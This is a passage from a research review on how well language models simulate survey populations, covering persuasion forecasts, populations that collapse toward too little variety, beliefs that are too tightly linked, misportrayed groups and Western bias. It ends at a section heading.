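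Predicting an average effect is also easier because many errors cancel. If a model overstates everyone's support by 10 points, with or without the message, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. Errors about individuals mostly cancel within each average, as do day-to-day changes in people's own answers.

Errors in predicting how strongly people react to a message do not cancel out. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The model was good at ranking messages by how well they would work, but much worse at predicting the size of their effects.

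Success with one kind of experiment may not carry over to others. In their first test, the Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only about half of the effects found in people. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins showed people's usual preference for the default option in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Many of these experiments rely on people reasoning badly, which the twins seldom did, whereas an experiment on persuasion mostly requires the model to recognise a convincing message.

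A researcher could therefore use a model to choose which appeals to security or to concern for others are worth testing on real people. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone. The researcher would still have to ask people to find out which of them each appeal will persuade.

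## Do simulated populations vary as much as real ones?

Simulated populations usually vary less than real ones, and the variation they do have often follows the wrong pattern. Researchers tend to call all of this collapse, but the word covers several faults, each of which can occur without the others:

- Too little spread: answers lie too close to the average.
- Clumping: people fall into a few types, with hardly anyone in between.
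- Exaggerated gaps: the types lie further apart than they do among real people.
- Overly tight beliefs: one answer gives away too much about a person's other answers.

Suppose a simulated country contains only hedonists and strict traditionalists. Its answers about tradition may be more spread out than a real country's, even though it has only two kinds of people.

### Too little spread

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic*, Powdthavee (2026) had six models from 2026 predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents on a scale from 1 to 10. Each prompt described one respondent's circumstances and attitudes, including household size, recent hardship and confidence in the police.

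Within an income group, people's answers had an average standard deviation of 2.17. The average was 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5, about 1 for three other models, and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna's variance was only 16% of the human variance, and Gemini's was 57%.

The models largely reproduced which groups vary most. Poor people differ from each other in life satisfaction more than better-off people do. In the lowest of ten income groups, the real standard deviation is about 45% above the human average, and Claude's was about 58% above its own, much smaller average. All six models also gave more varied answers for the unemployed than for people with jobs. A researcher could therefore use such a simulation to look for the groups whose life satisfaction varies most, but not to estimate how many of their members are very dissatisfied.

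Powdthavee checked whether Claude was simply applying a rule that poor people vary more. Removing income from 2,000 profiles barely changed the pattern. When he changed only the stated income, average satisfaction rose with income, but the spread did not steadily fall. The pattern must therefore come largely from the rest of the profile, such as work, education and hardship.

A simulated population's total spread can also look realistic for the wrong reason. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents from Round 11 of the ESS. Each prompt listed ten background facts about a real person and that person's answers to the 21 PVQ items. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other ESS questions, on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change.

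The table splits the variance of the answers into the part a statistical model could predict from the facts in the prompt and the part it could not. The variance of the real people's answers is 1.

| | Predictable from the profile | Left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The total variance in Gemini's answers is fairly close to the human total, but only because the profile accounts for about three times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's. Gemini gives similar answers when it simulates people with similar backgrounds and values, though real people like this still differ a great deal.

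How the variation in simulated answers compares with that in real ones also depends on the question. Asked about their interest in politics, 20.1% of the real people and 0.1% of the simulated ones answered "not at all interested", and GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" 88.6% of the time. But both models' answers varied more than people's on whether children should learn obedience.

### Measuring the shape of a population

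Xiao and colleagues developed three measures that describe a whole population. They treat each person's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire as a point in 44-dimensional space, so people with similar answers are close together.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby:

coverage = real people with a simulated person within distance r / all real people

Here r is the distance from the real person to their k-th nearest real neighbour, where k is a small number the researchers choose. Neighbourhoods are therefore smaller where people are closer together.

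Uniformity shows whether the simulated people clump together. It uses the Hopkins statistic, which comes from the study of how plants spread over a field:

H = A / (A + B)

A is the total distance from randomly placed points to their nearest simulated people. B is the total distance from the same number of randomly chosen simulated people to their nearest simulated neighbours. If the population is scattered at random, A and B are about equal and H is about 0.5. If it forms tight clumps, B is small and H approaches 1. If it forms a regular grid, H falls towards 0.

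Complexity estimates in how many independent ways people differ from those most like them:

complexity = −1 / average of ln(rᵢ / rₖ)

where rᵢ is the distance to a person's i-th nearest neighbour and the average covers all neighbours closer than the k-th. The measure works because neighbours accumulate faster when there are more directions to look in. If the distance doubles, the number of neighbours doubles along a line but quadruples on a flat surface.

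A simulated population can fail on just one measure. If real people are drawn as a round cloud of dots on a sheet of paper, there are three ways this can happen. If the simulated dots fill only a small disc in the middle, coverage is low, even though the dots are evenly scattered and differ in both directions. If they form tight piles all over the cloud, most real people may have a simulated neighbour, but H is close to 1. If they lie along a winding line that passes near almost everyone, complexity is about 1, because simulated people can differ only by their place on the line. In Xiao and colleagues' drawing of such a line, coverage is still 0.89.

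### What the measures found

For the main experiment, Xiao and colleagues made up 2,000 personas by combining 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, politics, hobbies, medical history and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five personality trait. They removed 856 that made no sense, such as a five-year-old accountant, and had eight models answer the questionnaire as each of the remaining 1,144. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 Americans from Twin-2K-500. The last four models in the table had extra training for role-play.

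| | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Correlation with assigned traits | Gap between high and low personas (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
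| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

The human coverage score is always 1.00 because a real person's nearest real neighbour can never be further away than the k-th nearest. A fresh sample of Americans would score somewhat lower, but most of the models would still fall short of it. None of the models comes close to people on all three measures.

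Qwen3-4B has the best coverage, at 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but only half the human complexity. At these levels of complexity, widening a neighbourhood by 10% would roughly quadruple the number of real people in it but only double the number of Qwen3-4B's personas.

MiniMax-M2-Her's simulated population is more complex than the human sample and has almost no clumps, but it covers only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. The model also hardly follows its personas. When each persona introduced itself three times in free text, only 17% of the variation in style came from differences between personas, and the rest came from differences between attempts by the same persona. Much of the population's complexity is therefore probably noise.

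Noise affects the human figure too. People answer questionnaires inconsistently, and random answers vary in every direction, so some of the 14.4 comes from inconsistency rather than differences between people. Xiao and colleagues do not separate the two.

The models' low complexity may also come partly from the prompts. The questionnaire measures five traits, and each prompt stated a level for all five. A model that only translated those levels into answers would produce people who differ in about five ways, and seven of the eight models have a complexity between 4.6 and 7.3. Such a model would also produce clumps, because each trait had only three levels. However, clumps also appeared when Qwen3-32B answered with profiles of the real participants, though the only evidence for this is a t-SNE map, and t-SNE can make groups look more separate than they are.

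Adding more personas did not close the gap. As Xiao and colleagues increased the sample from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity soon levelled off for humans, while the models' figures grew slowly and stayed far lower.

Role-play training mostly narrowed the population further. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version further trained on characters from literature. CoSER-Llama-8B used only the answers 1, 3 and 5, and 83.7% of its answers were 3. Similar training lowered Qwen3-32B's coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning (training by rewards), had higher complexity but even lower coverage.

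These results depend heavily on the task. On 131 moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the most complex answers of the eight models. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on personality, gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the dilemmas. Testing a model's variety on one questionnaire therefore reveals little about its variety on another.

The low coverage is hard to interpret, although Xiao and colleagues argue that comparing with Americans makes their estimates cautious, because the whole world's population would be harder to cover. Their personas came from several countries and combined attributes in ways that no census would, so even a perfect simulation of these invented people might not look like a sample of Americans. This problem affects the complexity figures less. The study also left out the leading general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it cannot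 show whether they do better.

### Exaggerated gaps between types

In the most faithful models, the gaps between high and low personas are very wide when measured in standard deviations, partly because personas of the same type vary too little. Answers run from 1 to 5, so two averages can differ by at most 4 points. Qwen3-32B's gap is 13.7 standard deviations, which means that personas with the same assigned level must typically differ from their average by less than 0.3 points.

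Values can have a similarly strong effect. In Suchecki and Florès' study, the profile produced 1.2 times as much variation in answers about obedience as there was in total among real people. For GPT-5-mini, two thirds of the variation produced by the profile came from a single PVQ item about following rules.

In other cases, the gaps between simulated groups were close to the human ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a survey about work as Lithuanian employees and then changed one fact in each profile. Changing whether the person was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and non-managers. For education, the figures were 0.33 in the models and 0.44 in people. In Powdthavee's study, satisfaction rose with income only 10% to 31% more steeply in the models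 than in people.

On the moral dilemmas that Xiao and colleagues used, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. In one example, the most conservative and the most liberal personas mostly gave the same neutral answer. So a simulated population can lose its variety without its members turning into caricatures of their political camps.

This is weaker evidence against stereotyping than it looks. The prompt told the model to judge each dilemma as an "impartial, third-person observer", which encourages it to set the persona's politics aside. The dilemmas asked whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. Real conservatives and liberals may largely agree about such disputes, but no people answered the dilemmas for comparison. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, used much shorter descriptions of each person and found that political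 views had very large effects on confidence in banks.

Stereotyping can also lead a model to refuse to play an atypical person, which such statistics miss. HER-32B refused to play one accountant, partly on the grounds that high neuroticism and low agreeableness were a poor fit for a stable accounting career. Such accountants exist, and Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept them in the sample.

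These results suggest that models exaggerate most when the prompt states something very close in meaning to the question. A label for extraversion has an enormous effect on questions about being outgoing, and a rule-following item has a very large effect on a question about obedience. But income has a roughly realistic effect on life satisfaction. If this is right, value prompts are especially risky for questions that nearly restate a value. But the studies differ in many other ways, so testing this would require a single experiment that compares both kinds of prompt.

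### Beliefs that hang together too tightly

Real people hold unexpected combinations of views. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how strongly a person's beliefs predict each other. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) used 52 attitude questions to measure constraint in 28 models and in the 2024 General Social Survey. The prompts described each simulated person by demographic traits.

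One measure was the share of variation that lies along a single main dimension. This share would be high if every opinion followed from how conservative a person is. The other was how much all the answers depend on each other. Across the models, simulated people had substantially more constrained beliefs than real Americans. The main dimension accounted for too much of the variation, and smaller patterns were missing. A population like this might have few people who combine, for example, liberal views on abortion with strict views on crime.

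When Barrie and Cerina controlled for demographic traits, constraint fell far more among the simulated people than among the real ones. Much of the simulated people's excess constraint therefore seems to come from the demographics in their personas. If a model uses the same few facts to answer questions about guns, religion and welfare, its answers will be correlated.

*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) compared 15 models with seven surveys and also found that models given little information about each person reduce real variety to "simplified typological structures".

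The same fault appears outside politics. On questions about work, *Probable but Not Valid* found that the average correlation between two answers was 0.36 in a typical language model and 0.25 among the 100 employees it was simulating. Such inflated correlations can lead researchers to report effects that do not exist. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven chains of influence, in which one attitude affects another through a third, that had no significant effect in the human data. Four of them were significant in the simulated data.

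Suchecki and Florès express the problem as a number of effective dimensions. For n questions, their measure works out as

dimensions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average squared correlation between two questions)

This measure would be 15 if answers to the 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if one answer determined all the others. People scored 9.67, Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. These scores imply a typical correlation between answers to two questions of about 0.20 for people and a little under 0.40 for the models.

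Here too, noise makes people look more varied than they are, because random errors in their answers weaken the correlations between them. In Ahn and colleagues' retest data, the reliability of Americans' answers was roughly 0.7. If that held for these questions, the human correlation without errors would be about 0.28, and the number of dimensions would drop from 9.67 to about 7. The same correction would lower the number to about 4 for GPT-5-mini, whose answers also vary from run to run. The gap would still be clear, but smaller than the published figures suggest. Barrie and Cerina's results probably need a similar correction, since their method accounts for chance in who took part in the survey but apparently not for careless answers.

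### Flattened and misportrayed groups

Too little variety is especially harmful when a simulation is used to represent a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) studied 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender. Its 3,200 participants answered open questions either as members of a group or as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions 100 times per identity.

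The models' answers varied less than the real members' answers on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five positions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 tended to use only three. When asked about life as a non-binary person, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. Real participants added that non-binary people do not all use the same pronouns.

This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each prompt contained only an identity, while the hundred real people also differed in many other ways. Fuller descriptions might have produced more variety.

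The other main finding does not have this problem. For some groups, the models sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. Each group had 24 comparisons, using six measures of similarity for each of the four models. When the topic was what it is like to belong to the group, the models sounded more like outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, posing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

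Wang and colleagues suggest that online text that explicitly mentions an identity is often written by people outside the group, so a prompt that names the identity would lead the model to draw on text about the group instead of text by its members. Their test with names supports this. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, but it worked less well for White men and women.

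They also object on moral grounds. Others have long spoken for disabled people, for example, and a simulation that repeats outsiders' ideas continues that history. A company that tests a product on simulated blind users may design it for blind people as sighted people imagine them.

### What causes the collapse?

One fairly well-established cause is that best guesses about individuals vary less than people's real answers. Powdthavee's prompt asked for a best guess, the answer the person would "most likely" give. Ordinary regression models trained on the survey also compressed the spread.

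However, changing the instruction may not be enough. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with 500 personas and a prompt that asked for typical answers. Eight answer options went unused, and that number stayed the same when the request for typical answers was removed. When the model stated probabilities instead of choosing, every option received some probability, so the rarer answers were lost when each persona had to pick one. The test used one model, one set of questions and only four facts about each person.

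Best guesses also cannot explain exaggerated gaps. In Suchecki and Florès' data, profiles predict 0.19 of the variance in people's answers, so an ideal guesser's answers would vary by about that much. The two models' profile-driven variation was larger, at 0.47 and 0.62.

Suchecki and Florès think the models rely too heavily on whichever fact is closest in meaning to the question. Caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change. Among real people it accounted for 25%, and country mattered more. When they withheld the three most influential facts for each question, about half of the variation tied to the profile disappeared, so these facts affect the answers. This would also explain the overly tight links between beliefs, since a few value items would drive the answers to many questions.

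Randomness in a model's answers does not make up for the missing individual differences. GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, and the variation between its answers for the same persona was only 12% as large as the variation among people that their profiles don't explain.

How training affects variety is mostly conjecture. Wang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the measure of error that models learn to reduce when they predict text, discourages variety because it rewards the likelier output. But cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of people answer yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 70% has an average cross-entropy of 0.61, while one that gives it 99% has 1.39. This training should therefore preserve disagreement, at least where the text contains it and the model learns it well. The loss of variety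 is more likely to come from the way people use the model, or from later stages of training.

Many researchers suspect that alignment training, which uses human preferences to shape an assistant's answers, makes simulated populations less varied. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which training with human feedback made a model's output considerably less diverse than training on example answers did. A preference for good answers would also fit a result in *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), where separately prompted agents chose the same answer most often when it seemed the rational one. But they also agreed about matters of taste, with 96% making the same choice on a question about food.

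None of this shows that alignment training causes simulated populations to collapse. Wang and colleagues found flat answers even in a model trained on data with moralising replies removed, although that model had still learned to behave as an assistant. Xiao and colleagues call alignment a "plausible, though unproven" contributor, and every model they tested had already undergone some alignment training.

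The obvious way to test the effect of alignment training is to give a model the same personas before and after it. Xiao and colleagues did not try this because models without the training follow persona instructions poorly, so any difference would be hard to interpret. Argyle and colleagues' backstories need no instructions, so giving them to both versions of a model would be a fairer test.

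## Are some countries and groups simulated worse than others?

Models simulate some countries and groups better than others. They are usually more accurate for rich, secular and well-educated people, though this depends on the model and the questions, and some of the apparent error may come from the surveys. Accuracy also depends a lot on whether a model given someone's country and background predicts how that particular person would answer or relies on a general idea of the country.

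### The person or the country?

Wang's experiment helps distinguish between these two possibilities. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 42 questions from ESS Round 11 as 685 respondents from each of 30 countries, using a profile of up to 20 background facts for each person.

Qwen was the more accurate of the two models. Its median correlation with the real country averages reached 0.52 when a short description included the country's name, and the name alone did just as well. With all 20 facts, the correlation was only 0.44. So extra facts about the respondents did not help the model rank countries, and facts about education, work and income made the ranking slightly worse.

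Wang also changed the country in every respondent's profile to a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. On questions with an ordinary answer scale, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right country name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The name clearly affected the answers, but it did not override everything else in the profile, because answers given under a wrong name fitted the named country hardly any better than the real one.

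The simulated answers barely matched those of real individuals, with a median correlation within countries of 0.028 at best. The background facts did contain some information about individuals' answers, since a conventional statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21, though Wang fitted that model to the real answers.

A model can do fairly well on countries and fail on individuals if its answers work roughly like this:

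simulated answer = assumption about the country + random variation

Every simulated Swede gets the same assumption, so the assumption cannot distinguish one Swede from another. Random variation makes the simulated Swedes differ, but in ways unrelated to the real people. Averaging 685 answers shrinks the random part to about a twenty-sixth of its size and leaves the assumption, which may be fairly accurate. When Wang ran the simulation twice, 95% of the variation within countries was random difference between runs, which fits this explanation.

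Wang's experiment cannot show whether the assumption about a country is knowledge or stereotype. *The Culture Within* (2026) offers some evidence of knowledge. Across 43 countries, people in countries that a model represents similarly internally also tend to give similar answers in the WVS. The correlations range from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone.

Even so, Qwen got little right beyond the rough order of countries. Its average answers were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. With full profiles, its country averages were only 28% as spread out as the real ones.

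Some of a model's apparent ignorance about a country comes from how the answer scale is presented. When Qwen was asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, its answers put the European countries in nearly the reverse of their real order, with a correlation of −0.82. The prompt gave only the numbers on the scale, without explaining that 1 meant strong agreement. Ten of the thirteen questions with reversed scales had a negative correlation. After Wang labelled the ends of the scales in words, adding the country's name improved the results for eight of the ten reversed questions tested.

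Larger models also make countries too alike. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could estimate how people in 90 societies rate everyday behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in various settings. The estimated differences between societies were 43% to 49% as large as the real ones. For a typical behaviour and setting, the estimates correlated with the real averages across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. These ratings measure norms, meaning what people find acceptable, and models might do better on values.

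### Country or social background?

Models may simulate some countries worse than others because countries differ in their mix of people. If Sweden has a larger share of graduates than Bulgaria, a model whose answers resemble those of graduates will match Sweden better, even if nationality itself makes no difference. Wightman, Bied and De Bie tested this explanation in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), using ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

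The models had no personas, so the results show whose views their default answers resemble. That still matters for simulation, because digital twins tend to stay close to a model's default. Each model answered ESS questions about values and opinions 20 times in English. Wightman and colleagues took its most common answer to each question and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people from Round 11:

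match = 1 − (distance between the two answers / number of answer options)

A person's overall score is the average over all questions. The table shows some of the gaps between groups, averaged over the ten models. The models match the first group in each pair better.

| Groups compared | Gap in average match |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
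| Women and men | 0.010 |

The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is larger than the gap within any of the 15 social attributes that Wightman and colleagues examined, which included education, occupation, religion and age. But it is still less than half a step on a five-point scale.

The gaps between countries barely changed when respondents were reweighted to give every country roughly the same mix of people, so differences in that mix seem to explain little of the gaps. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. However, the reweighting balanced religion less well than other attributes, and religion had the widest gap of any attribute, so it may still explain part of the difference between countries.

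Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in people's match scores. For every model, this was about as much as all 15 social attributes explained together, or more. Country and attributes combined explained 28% to 43%, so each explains some variation that the other does not.

On the 21 PVQ items, which measure Schwartz's values, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and compared with the social attributes. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained far more than the attributes did.

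This is roughly what Schwartz's work would lead one to expect, since average value priorities are similar across countries while individuals within each country differ widely. The other ESS questions concern matters such as adoption by same-sex couples, equal pay and European unification, where a country's politics and media have more influence. A Swede and a Bulgarian who care equally about tradition may still disagree about adoption. A country label is therefore likely to be less useful for simulating value profiles than for simulating opinions. (Wightman and colleagues compared raw PVQ answers, so a habit of giving high ratings also affects the match.)

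### Groups within one country

A persona prompt can also name a group within a country. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts against the answers of the 2,012 Singaporeans in the latest wave of the WVS. They used sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs, to define 98 groups of at least 30 people each. A model had to answer as, for example, a typical Singaporean who is Chinese and Buddhist, and its answer counted as correct if it matched that group's most common answer.

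GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time, and seven small open models averaged 45.0%. Tan and colleagues then trained the small models on the answers of 50 groups and tested them on the other 48, which combined attributes in new ways. The small models' average accuracy on these new groups rose to 62.4%. The best model after training, Sailor2 8B, went from 35.6% to 72.0%, while Phi-4-mini gained only three points.

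The table gives the average accuracy of the seven small models for some of the groups they had not seen in training.

| Group (people in the survey) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Malays aged 35–44 (41) | 38.1% | 56.9% |
| Malays aged 55–64 (46) | 39.7% | 55.2% |
| Chinese aged 16–24 (113) | 48.9% | 65.3% |
| Malay Muslims (227) | 44.0% | 62.5% |
| Chinese Buddhists (517) | 44.4% | 62.1% |
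| Indian Hindus (109) | 44.3% | 66.9% |
| Chinese Protestants (327) | 49.4% | 67.0% |

The training carried over to new groups, but these overlapped with groups the models had already learned about. For example, the models had learned how Chinese people and Buddhists answer the same 214 questions before they had to answer as Chinese Buddhists. They may also have learned mainly Singapore's most common answers, which are often right for any group. On 49 of the questions, all the groups had the same most common answer. Comparing the trained models with a rule that always gives Singapore's most common answer would show how much they learned about each group. The training improved open-ended replies only slightly, raising the models' win rate against GPT-4.1 by 2.2 points when another model judged how well each reply fitted the group's values.

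Tan and colleagues conclude that models favour young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Their figures support this for Protestants and, less strongly, for the young. The evidence on sex is very weak. Before training, the small models were right 44.8% of the time for men and 44.5% for women. With only ethnicity in the prompt, they did slightly better for Indians (44.6%) than for Chinese (44.1%), and worst for Malays (41.1%).

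Small samples may partly explain why models simulate minorities worse. The most common answer among 41 people can easily change if the survey reaches a few different people, so even a perfect model would miss it more often than the most common answer among 300. Tan and colleagues reply that the most common answer's lead over the runner-up is no smaller in small groups, but the same lead is less certain when fewer people were surveyed. Sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because models did better for the 113 Chinese respondents in the youngest age group than for the 307 aged 65 and over.

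No group in Tan and colleagues' tables was worse off after training, but they warn that training can widen inequality. Before training, the best-simulated group's average error was 28% smaller than the worst-simulated group's, and afterwards it was about 34% smaller. This relative gap grew while all the errors shrank. The absolute gap between the largest and smallest errors fell from about 0.08 of the answer scale to 0.07 among the groups defined by age and ethnicity, and it also fell in the other two sets of new groups. The results for Malays aged 55 to 64 are stronger evidence of inequality. They started with the second-lowest accuracy of the thirteen groups defined by age and ethnicity and had the smallest gain.

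### The Western lean

Many researchers have found that models' answers lean towards those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reviews an early study, from 2023, in which GPT-3.5 answered each World Values Survey question 1,000 times. Among 65 countries, its answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five OpenAI models' answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories, and found that the models' default answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with human feedback best matched Americans who were wealthier, better educated and more liberal.

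The usual explanation is that the training text overrepresents English and Western sources. Later training probably also contributes. Wightman and colleagues note that most models either refuse questions about gay rights and gender equality or answer in favour of equal rights, which alone would make their responses less like those of religious and conservative people.

Their results extend the pattern to differences within Europe, where the default answers were closest to those of richer, better-educated and less religious people. But the match was also better for people on farms or in the countryside than for city dwellers, and better than average for people who spend the least time online. The default answers therefore don't simply reflect the views of urban people who write a lot on the internet.

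The models' default answers, given when no society is named, resemble their own estimates for the United States more than what Americans actually report. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, the default answers of three of the four models were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the norms Americans actually reported ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness to the default answers.

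The direction of the error can also differ by country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave three leading models personal dilemmas from ten countries and compared their advice with World Values Survey answers. Overall, the advice was more individualist than people's answers, especially for Nigeria. For Japan it was less individualist, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes of the Japanese. Correcting every country's simulation for a Western lean would therefore make Japan's worse.

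Naming the country reduces the lean, although how much depends on the wording. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models for 13 countries and measured the distance between each model's answer and the real distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking GPT-5.4 to answer as if it came from the country reduced the average distance from 0.344 to 0.313. Asking it to predict how someone from the country would answer reduced it to 0.270. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B also did better when predicting, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two wordings worked equally well. (Since each model gave one answer and people's answers vary, the distance could not reach zero on most questions.)

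The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. Naming any of the last three moved Qwen3's predictions further from the real answers. Countries far from the default have more room for improvement, so their larger gains don't mean that models simulate Jordan better than Britain. The pattern does suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts better than small ones.

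Religion was the easiest subject for all four models to simulate, while trust in institutions was among the hardest. GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust reported in China and greatly overestimated trust in India. In Wang's European data, by contrast, trust in the police, parliament and courts was among the best-ranked subjects, with correlations near 0.80. A likely reason is that trust tends to follow wealth and clean government in Europe but not in China.

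Whether models do worse for poorer countries even when the prompt names them is less clear. Eriksson and colleagues found smaller errors for more developed societies in all four models, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. Most of this link disappeared when they took account of how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. That explains the errors without excusing them, since a model that falls back on typical norms will fail exactly those societies whose norms are unusual. (Value personas can reduce some of these country errors, as the next section explains.)

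### Does the language of the prompt help?

The evidence is mixed on whether asking a model questions in a group's language, such as Arabic, makes its answers more like that group's. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that matching the language of the questionnaire steers models towards a country's opinions better than existing methods do. Wedgwood and colleagues, however, found almost no benefit. When they translated the questions without naming a country, three of the four models gave answers slightly further from people's real ones, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly closer ones.

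The effect of prompting in the local language seems to depend on the model. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, using the local language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4's. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared English with Chinese prompts and found some differences for GPT and DeepSeek models, but no statistically significant differences for most other models and cultural dimensions.

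Language is also a poor guide to nationality, because many countries share a language. Eriksson and colleagues named the society in their prompts, and switching the prompts from English to the local language modestly improved the results. The models understated the differences between societies, and the switch removed 22% to 69% of that shortfall. But people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had received the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in English or Arabic.

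Models built for a region have a mixed record. SEA-LION, made for Southeast Asia, was the most accurate of the small models in Tan and colleagues' study before training. But in Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, small models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi all predicted their own regions less well than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did. Regional training may help a model outperform others of similar size but not much larger ones.

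### When the surveys compare badly

All these results treat the survey as the truth about each country. That requires the questions to work in the same way everywhere, which survey researchers call measurement invariance. It comes in degrees:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country.
- Metric invariance means that each question is also equally closely tied to the underlying value.
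- Scalar invariance means that people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers, whatever their country. Comparing averages requires this one.

Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that the WVS value dimensions lack even the first two levels of measurement invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. For the short PVQ in the ESS, they cite studies that found metric invariance. This level is enough to compare how values relate to other things in different countries, but not to compare average scores.

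Models seem to do best in Western countries, but the surveys also work best there, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. If a question about obedience means something different in Nigeria than in Sweden, a model may score poorly on Nigeria even if it represents Nigerians' values well. It may also score well just by reproducing how Nigerians use the answer scale.

Eriksson and colleagues' human data came from convenience samples in which, on average, 70% of respondents were students, but flaws in the samples are unlikely to account for most of the models' error. When one model, GPT-5, was asked about students specifically, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.30 with students' answers, compared with 0.28 in the original test. The samples' answers also matched those from nationally representative surveys fairly well on shared questions, with correlations across countries of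 0.73 for freedom of choice and 0.85 for belief in God.

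## What can restore the missing variation?

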